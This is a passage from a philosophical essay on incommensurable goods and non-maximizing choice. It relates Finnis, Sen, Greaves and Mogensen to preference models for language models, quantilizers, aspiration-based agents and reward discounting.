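*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed training language models by comparing answers in pairs instead of scoring each one. Developers first train a *preference model* to predict how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. They then train the language model toward a *Nash equilibrium*, a way of answering that no other would beat more than half the time.

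For the three toasts, the equilibrium is to write each kind a third of the time. Suppose the language model starts by writing the funny toast 80 percent of the time and the other two 10 percent each. Equal Bradley-Terry scores would not push it to change this mixture. But about 62 percent of the time, people would prefer the toast from a rival model that always wrote the short one, so Nash learning would push the model toward a more even mixture.

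This only partly resembles Finnis's advice to seek good answers without expecting a best one. Liu and colleagues show that if one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. In one of their examples, only 53, 52 and 51 percent of raters prefer the winning answer to each of its three rivals. Nearly half the raters prefer the rival in each comparison, but the model would never give it.

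In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a *general preference model* that can represent cycles with less computation than examining every pair. Its simplest form places answers on a circle instead of a line, and each answer tends to beat those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three toasts spaced evenly around the circle can each beat the next. More complicated versions use several circles.

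On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model prefers the better of two answers, this method raised the average score of a small model from 74.9 to 82.3 percent and that of a larger one from 90.6 to 91.9 percent. It also scored 100 percent on four sets of cyclic preferences, where Bradley-Terry models scored between 50 and 63 percent. But the researchers built those cycles by switching criteria between comparisons, rather than finding them in preferences anyone had expressed. They might compare A and B on honesty, for example, and B and C on helpfulness. A single ranking can get at most two of the three choices in such a cycle right, so 62 or 63 percent was close to the best possible score for a single scale.

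The benefits for the finished language model were mixed. In one comparison, a language model trained with general preferences won 45.6 percent of contests against GPT-4 Turbo, while one trained with Bradley-Terry scores won 42.1 percent. But the first model wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length its win rate was 36.1 percent, below the other model's 40.0 percent.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combined the two approaches by adding an ordinary difference in scores to a term that can run in cycles:

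preference for A over B = (r_A − r_B) + cyclic term

They tested all three methods on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark.

| Method | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model (best version) | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Combined model (best version) | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the combined model's results on questions with several equally valid answers, where the larger model's score rose from 73.5 to 74.5 percent. These percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, which would make the improvement a single question. Gains this small do not show that cycles in human judgment matter much in practice, and a model with more adjustable parts might do slightly better for other reasons.

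Some developers prefer to keep the single scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often intransitive, but treats the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to them. Its developers correct or give less weight to choices that conflict with a model checked against verified examples. This is reasonable when the conflicts come from mistakes, but it would also remove real differences in what people want.

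None of these methods can represent an inability to compare. A preference model that allows cycles still predicts a probability for every pair, so a prediction of 50 percent is as ambiguous as two equal scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as giving each option a range of values, so that A would count as better than B only if A's whole range were higher. *Diverging Preferences* takes a similar approach, predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer. This improved the identification of disputed pairs by 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. However, the method was designed to find disagreement between people and would not show whether any of them was unable to choose.

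### Misjudged goods and incomparable ones

The studies are evidence against the idea that people judge answers on a single scale. They offer much weaker support for Finnis, because people also misjudge things that are comparable. If a hundred people guess which of two jars holds more beans, they will disagree, some will change their minds on a second look, and others will say they can't tell. With three jars, most people might even guess that the first holds more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, although each jar holds a definite number of beans.

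New natural law theorists can reply that their theory predicts this disagreement. If reason supplies no common scale, people have to rely on their own commitments and feelings and on the standards of their communities, all of which vary. Two careful people will then often rank the same options differently without either being mistaken. The disputes over length and style in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 fit this prediction. The theory also predicts more agreement where a shared standard settles what counts as better. The designers' ratings fit that, since the designers agreed most about whether a picture contained the right text and least about whether its colours were harmonious.

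Other theories predict these results too. Someone who thinks every picture has a definite amount of value can say that a spelling mistake is easier to see than a clash of colours. An economist can say that people have different tastes. The disputes also have little to do with basic goods, since two people who disagree about how long a recipe should be may want the same dinner.

A more useful experiment would ask raters to choose between options that serve different basic goods, such as a job that protects their health and one that keeps them near their friends. Researchers would then give them more facts and more time. If the raters had been misjudging a definite total, their answers should converge, as the visitors' guesses would if they could count the beans. If Finnis is right, many careful raters should keep disagreeing or declining to choose, even after the researchers slightly improve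 one of the jobs. Lasting disagreement alone would not prove him right, because mere differences in taste would produce it too.

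## Whether rational choice must maximize

Someone who knows all the facts about two jobs may still be unable to rank them, yet have to take one. If reason always required the best option, that person could not choose rationally. Finnis thinks reason requires less. His basic principle of practical rationality is that people should act for the sake of at least one basic good and follow through until they realize it in some way, which amounts to not acting pointlessly. Moral principles then exclude some options that do have a point, such as those that aim to damage a basic good and those that impose burdens on strangers that the chooser would not impose on friends. Efficiency can settle technical questions, but Finnis thinks that in other cases several incompatible options usually remain, each right in the sense of not being wrong.

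### Optimal and maximal options

A distinction that Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, applies to incomplete rankings makes this idea more precise. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is *maximal* if no available option is better. Writing ≻ for "better than",

x is optimal when x ≽ y for every available y

x is maximal when there is no available y such that y ≻ x

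If every pair of options is comparable, an option that nothing beats is at least as good as all the others, so every maximal option is also optimal. If some options are incomparable, a maximal option may not be optimal, as in Maya's case if neither legal career is comparable with the musical one.

| Option | Is another option better? | Is it at least as good as all the others? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
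| Law | Yes, law with an extra $500 | No | Neither |
| Law with an extra $500 | No | No | Maximal |
| Music | No | No | Maximal |

Maya has two maximal options and no optimal one, so she cannot follow an instruction to choose the best career. She can follow an instruction not to take a career when a better one is available, by ruling out law at the lower salary and taking either of the others. Any finite list of options has at least one maximal option, as long as "better than" never runs in a circle.

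Sen applies this to the donkey that starved between two bales of hay. In his more interesting version, the donkey cannot rank the bales, rather than being indifferent between them. Neither bale is optimal, but both are maximal, and eating either is better than starving. Sen stresses that people often have to choose before they have finished judging, and that sometimes they never finish.

He counts taking a maximal option as maximizing. In that sense Maya maximizes whichever career she picks, and Finnis could agree that reason requires this once the immoral options are gone. But Finnis rejects the demand for an optimal option where none exists. An agent that always takes a maximal option doesn't seem irrational, because it never passes up a better one.

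The philosopher Isaac Levi had a stricter standard, which allows only options that come first on at least one reasonable set of weights. Of the three replies to the novelist, A was helpful, B was candid, and C was moderately good on both counts. C never comes first, but it is still maximal if neither A nor B beats it on every reasonable set of weights. Levi would reject it. This is good advice if the weights are guesses at a correct exchange rate, because C is then certain not to be the best reply. But if Finnis is right that no correct rate exists, the novelist loses nothing by getting C.

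Choosing among maximal options is more troubling when other people lose out. Boot (2017), in *Problems of Incommensurability*, imagines 1,000 patients and enough money to treat 500. Half have a serious form of a disease, and each would gain the equivalent of one extra year in full health from treatment. The other half have a milder form and would each gain two. Treating the milder cases would produce 1,000 years and treating the serious ones 500, but the serious cases have the greater need. Sen has written that irreducibly different values pose no problem when our weights for them are clear enough. Boot replies that finding the weights is the whole problem. He thinks reason cannot weigh need against benefit impartially here, so the hospital cannot fully justify its choice to whichever group it refuses.

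Mather (2002), in *Law-making and Incommensurability*, is less worried. He argues that lawmakers can settle such conflicts using moral principles, traditions, prudence and intuition, and that the result is not irrational even though reason neither requires nor forbids it. Boot is right that the hospital cannot honestly tell the refused patients that the others had a stronger claim. But it could hold a lottery, or follow a rule that the public adopted before anyone knew who would fall ill, and either would give those patients a reason they could accept. A hospital that maximizes years of health can answer them more quickly, but only because it gives need no weight.

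### Settling for enough

The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in the 1950s that people seldom compare all their options. They set an *aspiration level*, look at the options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. Simon called this *satisficing*. A family selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above $300,000, and to lower the figure if no such offer comes within three months. A maximizer can approve of this, because waiting for more offers has drawbacks too.

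In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), Michael Slote defended a bolder kind of satisficing, in which people turn down something better that they could have without giving anything up. His example is an office worker who has had a good lunch and isn't hungry. The worker would enjoy one of the free snacks beside the desk but declines because things are fine as they are.

The usual objection, which Philip Pettit made in a 1984 exchange with Slote, is that people who believe one option is better already have a reason to take it, and need some reason not to. Any reason for stopping at "enough" may turn out to be a reason for thinking that enough is best. If the office worker values moderation, for example, declining the snack may be the better option, in which case the worker is not satisficing.

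The objection does not work if there is always a better option. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that improves forever. Whenever the owner opens the bottle, waiting another day would have been better, but never opening it is worst of all. No day is even maximal, so the owner can only pick one when the wine is good enough. The case is unrealistic, but it shows that rationality cannot require maximizing in every possible situation.

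Finnis's chooser is not a satisficer in Slote's sense. Slote's office worker accepts a ranking of the options and knowingly takes one below the best, whereas Maya knows of nothing better than music. Finnis is stricter than Slote, since he would think it unreasonable to settle for a remedy that only relieves pain when another relieves pain and also heals. The complaint that a satisficer knowingly takes less than is available therefore does not apply to Finnis's view.

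### Goods that call for something other than more

Sen argues that a ranking of results may also fail to settle a choice because people care how a result comes about. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, yet refuse to rush over and take it. She would end up in the same chair either way, but rushing for it would be rude.

Elizabeth Anderson developed this kind of point into a theory of rationality in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She holds that people properly value different things in different ways, for instance by loving, respecting, admiring or using them, and that rational action expresses the attitude that suits its object. Loyalty is part of valuing a friend, so someone who would betray one friend to gain two has misunderstood friendship, even if the betrayal would lead to more friendship overall. On this view, people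 could not work out what to do from a ranking of outcomes alone, even a complete one.

A defender of maximizing can try to put loyalty into the ranking. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for each friend it betrays. It will then betray one friend today if that saves it from betraying five next year. To stop this, the designer could make the agent count only betrayals it commits now. The agent would then stay loyal each time, and one could still describe it as maximizing a score. But the score would be different for every agent and every moment, so it could no longer measure how good the world is overall, and maximizing it would no longer mean bringing about the greatest net good.

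Foot (1985), in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, objects to that instruction on different grounds. She thinks people find utilitarianism compelling because it seems that it can never be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. She replies that "better state of affairs", in the sense this thought requires, has no meaning apart from particular virtues. Benevolent people want others to be safe and well, so they can sensibly say that a rescue that saves five people turned out better than one that saves two. But justice is also a virtue, and it would forbid the rescue if the five could be saved only by killing a sixth person. Foot denies that there is any standpoint outside the virtues from which the just person has chosen the worse result.

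Foot and Finnis both conclude, for different reasons, that the utilitarian's instruction lacks the meaning it appears to have. Finnis says that the goods in the total have no common measure. Foot's argument would be unaffected even if everything that benevolent people care about had a common measure. It also applies to choices between one death and five, where only one kind of good is involved and Finnis has to add a separate claim about persons. But it is less useful to Maya, who is choosing between two decent careers and is not tempted to be unjust.

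In a reply to Foot the same year, Samuel Scheffler argued that the puzzle survives without the phrase "better state of affairs". If killing is so objectionable, it seems odd that nobody may kill once to prevent five other killings. That is a fair challenge, and Foot has to answer it by explaining what justice requires. But a utilitarian can't answer it by appealing to the greatest total good without first showing that there is such a total.

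### Choosing when the reasons run out

Maya still has to pick a career. New natural law theorists say that she can follow her feelings or her earlier commitments.

Koons thinks that neither feelings nor commitments can settle a choice between incomparable goods. He says a rational person does not act on a feeling merely because it is there. Wanting to do something is evidence that it would be good to do, and if the goods are truly incomparable, that evidence is misleading. Even if feelings count, each is only one more item to weigh. They can also conflict. Maya may feel more drawn to music today, expect more enjoyment from law, and expect to regret giving up music least. Koons asks which of these feelings she should follow.

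The best reply is that a feeling does not have to be weighed. When two friends toss a coin to decide who drives, they have already judged that either would do, and the coin adds no reason in favour of either. Maya can let her liking for music settle the matter in the same way. Choosing this way is better than tossing a coin because she is more likely to practise. If her feelings conflict, she can follow any of them, because each leads to an option that is no worse than any other. In his question, Koons assumes that some feeling must make one career better, which his opponents deny.

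This reply works less well for the Golden Rule, where feelings help decide what people may do to others. A man who does not mind noise could sincerely accept a neighbour's drumming at midnight and conclude that he may drum too. To avoid that conclusion, he would have to ask how he would want others to treat something he does mind. That is sensible, but it requires him to compare his neighbour's loss of sleep with burdens of a different kind, and he cannot make that comparison using his own feelings about drumming.

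Koons objects that a commitment settles nothing if people are free to cancel the priority it sets. He compares the result to what Kierkegaard called the despair of not being a self.

Finnis's example of the speed limit suggests an answer. Legislators may change the limit next year, but that does not excuse a driver who breaks it today. A standard can bind people until someone revises it properly, and a passing reluctance to follow it is not a proper ground for revision. Commitments also change a person's circumstances. After five years, Maya will have skills, colleagues and pupils, so she will lose more by abandoning music than she would have on the first morning.

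Koons can answer that in Maya's case the legislator and the driver are the same person. This is a real difference, but if Maya changes her mind before she has signed anything, she exchanges one good career for another and loses nothing. We still need to explain why she should not change every year. Frequent changes sometimes leave people worse off in every way, as when a trader exploits gaps in their preferences. But short spells in law and music would give Maya a little of both, which neither full career offers. To say that she would be wasting her life, one has to judge that a fine career in one field is better than dabbling in two.

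Koons can consistently make this judgment because he thinks some combinations of goods are better than others. Finnis may want to make it too. He tells people to be guided by *integral human fulfilment*, the realization of all the basic goods in all persons and communities. Koons argues that if this ideal requires people to give up some goods for a better balanced life, it requires them to compare packages of goods. Finnis could reply that the ideal excludes only arbitrary neglect of a good, but then the ideal gives Maya no reason to stop dabbling. The natural law account of commitment is more convincing if incomparability is limited.

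### Quantilizers

AI researchers have also looked for agents that do not maximize, mainly because they fear what a powerful maximizer would do with a flawed goal. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. It works in three steps:

1. The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability. This could be the probability that a human would take the action.
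2. The quantilizer sorts the actions by expected utility.
3. It picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities as they were.

If *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the top tenth. An action that had probability *p* in the base distribution now has probability *p*/0.1 if it falls within that tenth, and 0 if it falls below. So no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, and if every action has a cost of zero or more, it follows that

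expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose a flawed utility function ranks a disastrous plan highest, and a human would choose that plan once in 10,000 times. A maximizer would choose it every time, while a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 would choose it once in 1,000 times. *When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's proof that if designers limit how much more likely any action may become, no other method achieves a higher expected utility than quantilization.

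*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten. Someone who can't tell which apple is bad is still very likely to be safe picking at random. But the designer still has to estimate the possible harm and decide how much risk to accept.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, relates quantilizing to satisficing. A satisficer might reach its aspiration level by building a maximizer and delegating the task to it. A quantilizer probably won't do this if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. This is because increases in risk multiply across steps. If a disaster takes three separate steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability in the base distribution is one in a million. If the agent quantilizes afresh at each step with *q* at 0.1, each step may become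 ten times as likely, and the disaster could become 1,000 times as likely.

None of this removes Finnis's objection, because a quantilizer has to rank its actions on one scale before it picks from the top. If it were choosing among 100 possible letters to the novelist, the weights on helpfulness and candour would determine which letters made the top ten. Bad weights would do less damage, since the system would not seek out the one letter that exploits them most. But an exchange rate that nobody can justify could still put one letter in the top ten and keep another out. The ranking stops mattering only at *q* = 1, where the system imitates the base distribution.

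### Agents that stay within limits

A more radical approach avoids a single scale altogether. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits instead of optimizing one value. The human body, for example, must keep its temperature, blood sugar and water content within certain ranges, and extra sugar can't make up for a fatal fever.

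In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) turned a similar idea into an algorithm. The user chooses several measures and a set of acceptable totals, called an *aspiration set*. In their example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The algorithm calculates which expected totals the agent could still achieve after each possible action. It then randomizes among actions so that the expected totals fall within the set, and updates the aspiration for the next step.

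With only one measure, the mixing is simple. Imagine that an agent should bring home ten apples on average, and that one market always supplies 14 and another always supplies 8. It should visit the first market with probability *p*, where

14*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10

so *p* is one third. In larger problems many different mixtures will do, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom for safety. For example, the agent can favour actions that resemble a trusted default, or that avoid situations in which a malfunction could make events very unpredictable. They advise against maximizing these safety measures too, and suggest making safer actions more probable without always taking the safest.

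The algorithm is guaranteed to succeed if the aspiration is achievable, but only in finite problems where the agent knows the probability of every result and can never return to an earlier situation. A version that learns by trial and error is at an early stage. *Aspiration based Q learning* reports promising results only for multi-armed bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payouts.

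This design comes much closer to escaping Finnis's objection than a quantilizer does, because the agent never adds its measures into one value. The user sets the trade-offs in the aspiration set. The shopper who asks for ten pieces of fruit of either kind has adopted an exchange rate of one apple to one orange, which Finnis allows people to do.

The design still fits Finnis's account badly because it treats every total in the aspiration set as equally acceptable. An agent that could buy the same fruit for five euros might pay ten, which Finnis would call inefficient. A designer could add a rule against choosing a plan if another is cheaper and no worse in any other way. This would leave the agent with maximal options inside the limits.

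The other feature is harder to change. The set must be *convex*, meaning that if two totals are acceptable, every total on the straight line between them is acceptable too. Suppose Maya would be happy with 30 years of music or 30 years of law. The set must then include 15 years of each. An agent choosing for her could reach that average by tossing a coin between two full careers or by making her switch halfway through. Because it considers only expected totals, it would treat the two plans as equally successful. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring plans whose results vary less, but that would favour the switch.

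Limits also do not capture what Anderson means by loyalty. Dima and colleagues show how to keep the probability of an undesirable event below a chosen level, so a designer could require that the chance of betraying a user stay under 1 percent. If some plan achieves it, the designer could even set the limit at zero, and the agent would never betray anyone, which is what users need. But a friend who allowed a small chance of betrayal would misunderstand friendship even if the betrayal never happened.

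## Not knowing the long-run consequences

Finnis says that a genuine consequentialist assessment "could never end, and could begin anywhere", so in reason it should never begin. He means that the alternatives open to a person are innumerable. Someone with a free Saturday could visit a friend, take up the cello, write to a prisoner, or do any of these an hour later. This is a different objection from saying that nobody can foresee the consequences. A person with only two options may have no idea how either will turn out, and a computer with a complete table of chess endgames can look up the result of each of many moves.

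The number of alternatives is the smaller problem. People can reject whole classes of options at once, and they can compare two acts without surveying the rest. As Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), they only have to estimate the difference in value between the two acts, not the total value of each. So the assessment can begin, although it may never show that anyone has found the best option. Finnis's remark that it "could begin anywhere" has more force, since the verdict may depend on which options come to mind.

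He adds that nobody should ignore foreseeable consequences. But he thinks the side effects of every choice are incalculable. In his view, it is always reasonable to disregard some of them and often reasonable to disregard them all, which a consequentialist can't do as easily.

### Small acts and later births

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a story from the priest Max Tremmel. Johann Kühberger, Tremmel's predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, told him that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, anyone who had delayed Kühberger on his way to the river that day would have changed the twentieth century.

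In *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, the philosopher James Lenman (2000) argued that ordinary acts have effects on this scale all the time, because small changes in timing affect who is born. Greaves gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. Both of them then make the rest of their journeys at slightly different times, and so delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A difference of seconds is very likely to mean that a different sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and their descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old woman.

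MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) sets out Lenman's argument step by step. Acts that affect who is born usually have massive and inscrutable effects. Many morally important acts affect who is born, and a great many trivial acts help to cause those acts. The foreseeable consequences of all these acts are therefore "a drop in the ocean", and a theory that judges acts by their total consequences gives us almost no guidance.

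G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart hoped that the effects of an act die away, like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of births an act affects should grow with each generation.

Perhaps the good and bad effects will roughly cancel out. Greaves thinks this is wrong too, and a simple model shows why. Suppose helping the old woman does 1 unit of foreseeable good and has 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit. Many of these will cancel, but the average size of what remains, in one direction or the other, is about

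√(2 × 10,000 / π) ≈ 80 units

The foreseeable unit affects the overall result only if the other effects balance exactly, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. Helping turns out better than not helping in about 50.4 percent of cases.

### Cancelling in expectation

A consequentialist can accept all this and still recommend helping. Decisions depend on *expected* value, and here the unforeseeable effects do cancel. Suppose that helping might lead to a tyrant's birth in the next century, which would make history worse by *d*. Not helping might have the same result, and nothing suggests that either is more likely. If *p* is the probability in each case, the tyrant contributes

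*p* × *d* − *p* × *d* = 0

to the difference in expected value between the two acts. The same goes for every other unforeseeable effect, so helping is better by the 1 unit that anyone could foresee.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle leads to contradictions if people apply it without restriction. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know only that its cover has a single colour. The probability that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one fifth if they are red, blue, green, yellow and black.

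Greaves answers that this shows only that the principle needs limits. Someone who knows nothing about a coin except that it has two sides should still give heads a probability of one half, and medical researchers rely on similar reasoning when they interpret trials. Elinor Mason reaches a similar conclusion in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), although Mason thinks nobody can give the principle an independent defence. Mason's reason for keeping it is that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether, not only consequentialism.

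Greaves seems right about the old woman. For every story in which helping her leads to a tyrant, there is an exact counterpart in which not helping her leads to one. Unlike in the book example, there are no rival ways of dividing up the possibilities.

### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the old woman's *simple*. In a *complex* case, people have some reason to think that one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better, some reason to think the other act's will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

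Mogensen's main example compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Anyone who considered only these effects would give to the malaria charity.

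Saving children also affects the size of the population. The survivors may have children of their own, while parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Some of the studies Mogensen cites find that the fall in births fully offsets the lives saved, and others find that it only partly does. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good. It would put more strain on wildlife and natural resources, but it might also produce more inventions. Governments may also provide less health care if foreign donors pay for it.

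None of these arguments has an exact counterpart for the opposite conclusion. The evidence that larger populations invent more and the evidence about wildlife are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to treat them as cancelling out.

Greaves notes that the same structure appears in choices about a job, a university course or whether to have children, and that most people make these choices without paralysis. She suggests that people may be too troubled by uncertainty about charities, or that the structure she describes isn't the real source of their unease.

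### Two unranked ways to save lives

According to Greaves and Mogensen, a reasonable person in a complex case may have *imprecise* probabilities. Such a person has a set of probability functions that each fit the evidence, rather than a single probability for each possibility.

Suppose a charity can build a clinic that will certainly save 40 lives, or a flood wall that will save 100 lives if the river floods and none if it doesn't. The evidence supports any probability of flooding from 0.3 to 0.7. A slightly larger clinic would save 41 lives.

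| Probability of flood | Clinic | Larger clinic | Flood wall (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 41 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 41 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 41 | 70 |

The wall is better than the clinic if the probability is above 0.4 and worse if it is below. The larger clinic is certainly better than the smaller one, but it isn't better than the wall at every probability in the range. Maya's choice between law and music has the same pattern, and a set of utility functions can also produce it. Here every life counts the same and only lives are at stake, so a ranking can have gaps even if all goods have a common measure.

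The two kinds of gap need different remedies. A better survey of the river might narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.7, which would make the wall the better choice. Someone who knew whether the river would flood would have no difficulty choosing, but Finnis's superhuman judge would still have no best answer to find.

The charity could also close the gap by settling on one probability as its best guess. Greaves accepts that this may be the right response, because many theorists think rational people always have precise probabilities. But moving the guess from 0.45 to 0.35 would reverse the decision, and the example assumes that the evidence supports both figures. The charity would be choosing a probability much as a developer chooses a weight for candour.

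Mogensen considers the *maximality rule*, which permits an act as long as no alternative has higher expected value on every probability function in the set. It permits both the clinic and the wall. He argues that under this rule, a donor who cares only about the overall good need not prefer funding bed nets to funding treats for sick children. He does not insist that the rule is correct, and he is inclined to think the bed nets are the better choice, but he knows of no decision theory that supports this verdict without understating how uncertain we are.

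The philosopher Adam Elga has raised a difficulty for imprecise probabilities. In his example, one bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. If the probability of the claim ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of each bet ranges from a loss of $2.50 to a gain of $7.50. The maximality rule therefore allows an agent to refuse each bet in turn and pass up a sure $5. As with Maya's money pump, an agent can avoid this by comparing whole plans in advance, because taking both bets is better than refusing both.

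Under another rule, the agent chooses the act with the best worst-case expectation. This rule favours the clinic, because 40 is more than 30, and a machine that followed it would face no gaps. Mogensen objects that such pessimism may be rationally permissible but surely isn't required.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people are not only uncertain about possible futures but also unable to conceive of many relevant ones. For example, a civil servant in 1900 could not have given even an imprecise probability to the effects of social media on elections.

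In an essay also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) sets out the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one act to another for the good of everyone, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the preferred act a higher expected value. Second, we have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts. So concern for the good of everyone never justifies preferring one act to another.

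One might reply that effects nobody has thought of should cancel out, since we have no idea whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that each newly discovered effect should change our view of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. This is not enough by itself, because learning that a coin is bent towards heads also breaks a symmetry, yet 50 percent was the right probability of heads before we knew. His stronger reason is that we already have evidence about the undiscovered effects, and this evidence conflicts. That makes the problem a complex case in Greaves's sense, and it gives no reason to doubt that one should help the old woman.

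*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a 2026 reply, rejects the first premise and recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular acts. Most people decide this way, and Finnis would presumably approve. But a consequentialist who takes this advice still has to explain why the reasons that come to mind are a guide to total welfare.

### A standard of rightness or a guide to action

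Defenders of consequentialism often say that it is a theory of what makes acts right and need not tell anyone how to find the right acts. For example, the fastest way home may be through the tunnel even if no driver knows it. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online reply that shares its title with Lenman's article, argues that we should settle what matters before asking whether we can track it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, says that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than sceptical arguments should trouble people who believe in a world independent of their minds.

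This is a good answer to Lenman, but it doesn't help against Finnis. It assumes that one of the two acts has better total consequences, even if nobody will ever know which, and Finnis denies that "better" has a definite meaning there. He objects to consequentialism as a standard, whereas the cluelessness objection is to its use as a guide. The answer is also of little use to engineers, who have to build something that acts.

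Cluelessness is a problem for non-consequentialists too because, as Greaves says, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. Finnis requires people to serve the common good of their communities and to be efficient. A health minister who follows him and is deciding whether to accept foreign bed nets should consider the possible effects on population and on public health services, because these are foreseeable enough that the minister should not ignore them.

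Finnis has more ways to respond, however. He calls responsibility for "over-all net good" an absurd burden, so the minister can concentrate on reducing malaria. He also thinks a society's commitments and moral judgments largely determine how much foresight its law demands. And his prohibitions on lying and intentional killing do not depend on long-run effects. DiGiovanni similarly thinks rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay objects that its argument would also undermine other ways of making decisions. That seems true of a general duty to improve the world, but much less true of a promise to visit someone in hospital.

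### How machines cut off the future

A maximizing agent that gave full weight to the distant future might base its choices entirely on guesses about it. Mogensen cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If the agent estimated that two charities differed by even this much in their effect on that risk, the difference would outweigh all the children either charity could help. Nobody can measure such a small effect, so the agent's choice would depend on errors in its estimates.

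In practice, designers usually limit how far ahead an agent looks. In reinforcement learning they often use a *discount factor*, the fraction γ from the example of Ana's delayed evenings:

total = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

If γ is 0.99 and no reward is above 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, even if the rewards go on forever. Discounting makes the agent's task well defined, but it also gives distant rewards almost no weight.

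| Discount factor | Weight after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | Practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Discounting would remove most of the practical difficulty that Lenman describes, because the effects of people whose births depend on the agent's timing would stop counting while those people were still very young. But it does this by ignoring later effects, whether or not the agent can foresee them. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and takes one step a day. It can save 1 unit today by using a cheap tank that is certain to leak in 1,000 days, less than three years away, causing 10,000 units of damage. With γ at 0.99, the damage counts for only about 0.43 units, so the agent uses the cheap tank even though it foresees the leak.

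Some discounting is justified. If there is a 1 percent chance at each step that the task will end and nothing later will matter, a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 is exactly right. A designer may also decide to leave the next century out of a parcel-sorting robot's objective, and Finnis could accept that as a reasonable limit on a limited task. But if the agent is meant to pursue the overall good, the discount needs a moral defence, and Mogensen quotes Broome's remark that most philosophers oppose giving later events less weight merely because they are later. Moving γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a reward 1,000 steps away count more than 8,000 times as much, and the designer could not have chosen between those figures by calculating the total good.

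A language model that gets one score for each finished answer has an even sharper cut-off. Events after the user reads the answer affect training only if the scoring program, or the people whose judgments it was trained on, predicted them.

### Whether better forecasts would help

AI systems have become very good at predicting near-future events. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that in a separate comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

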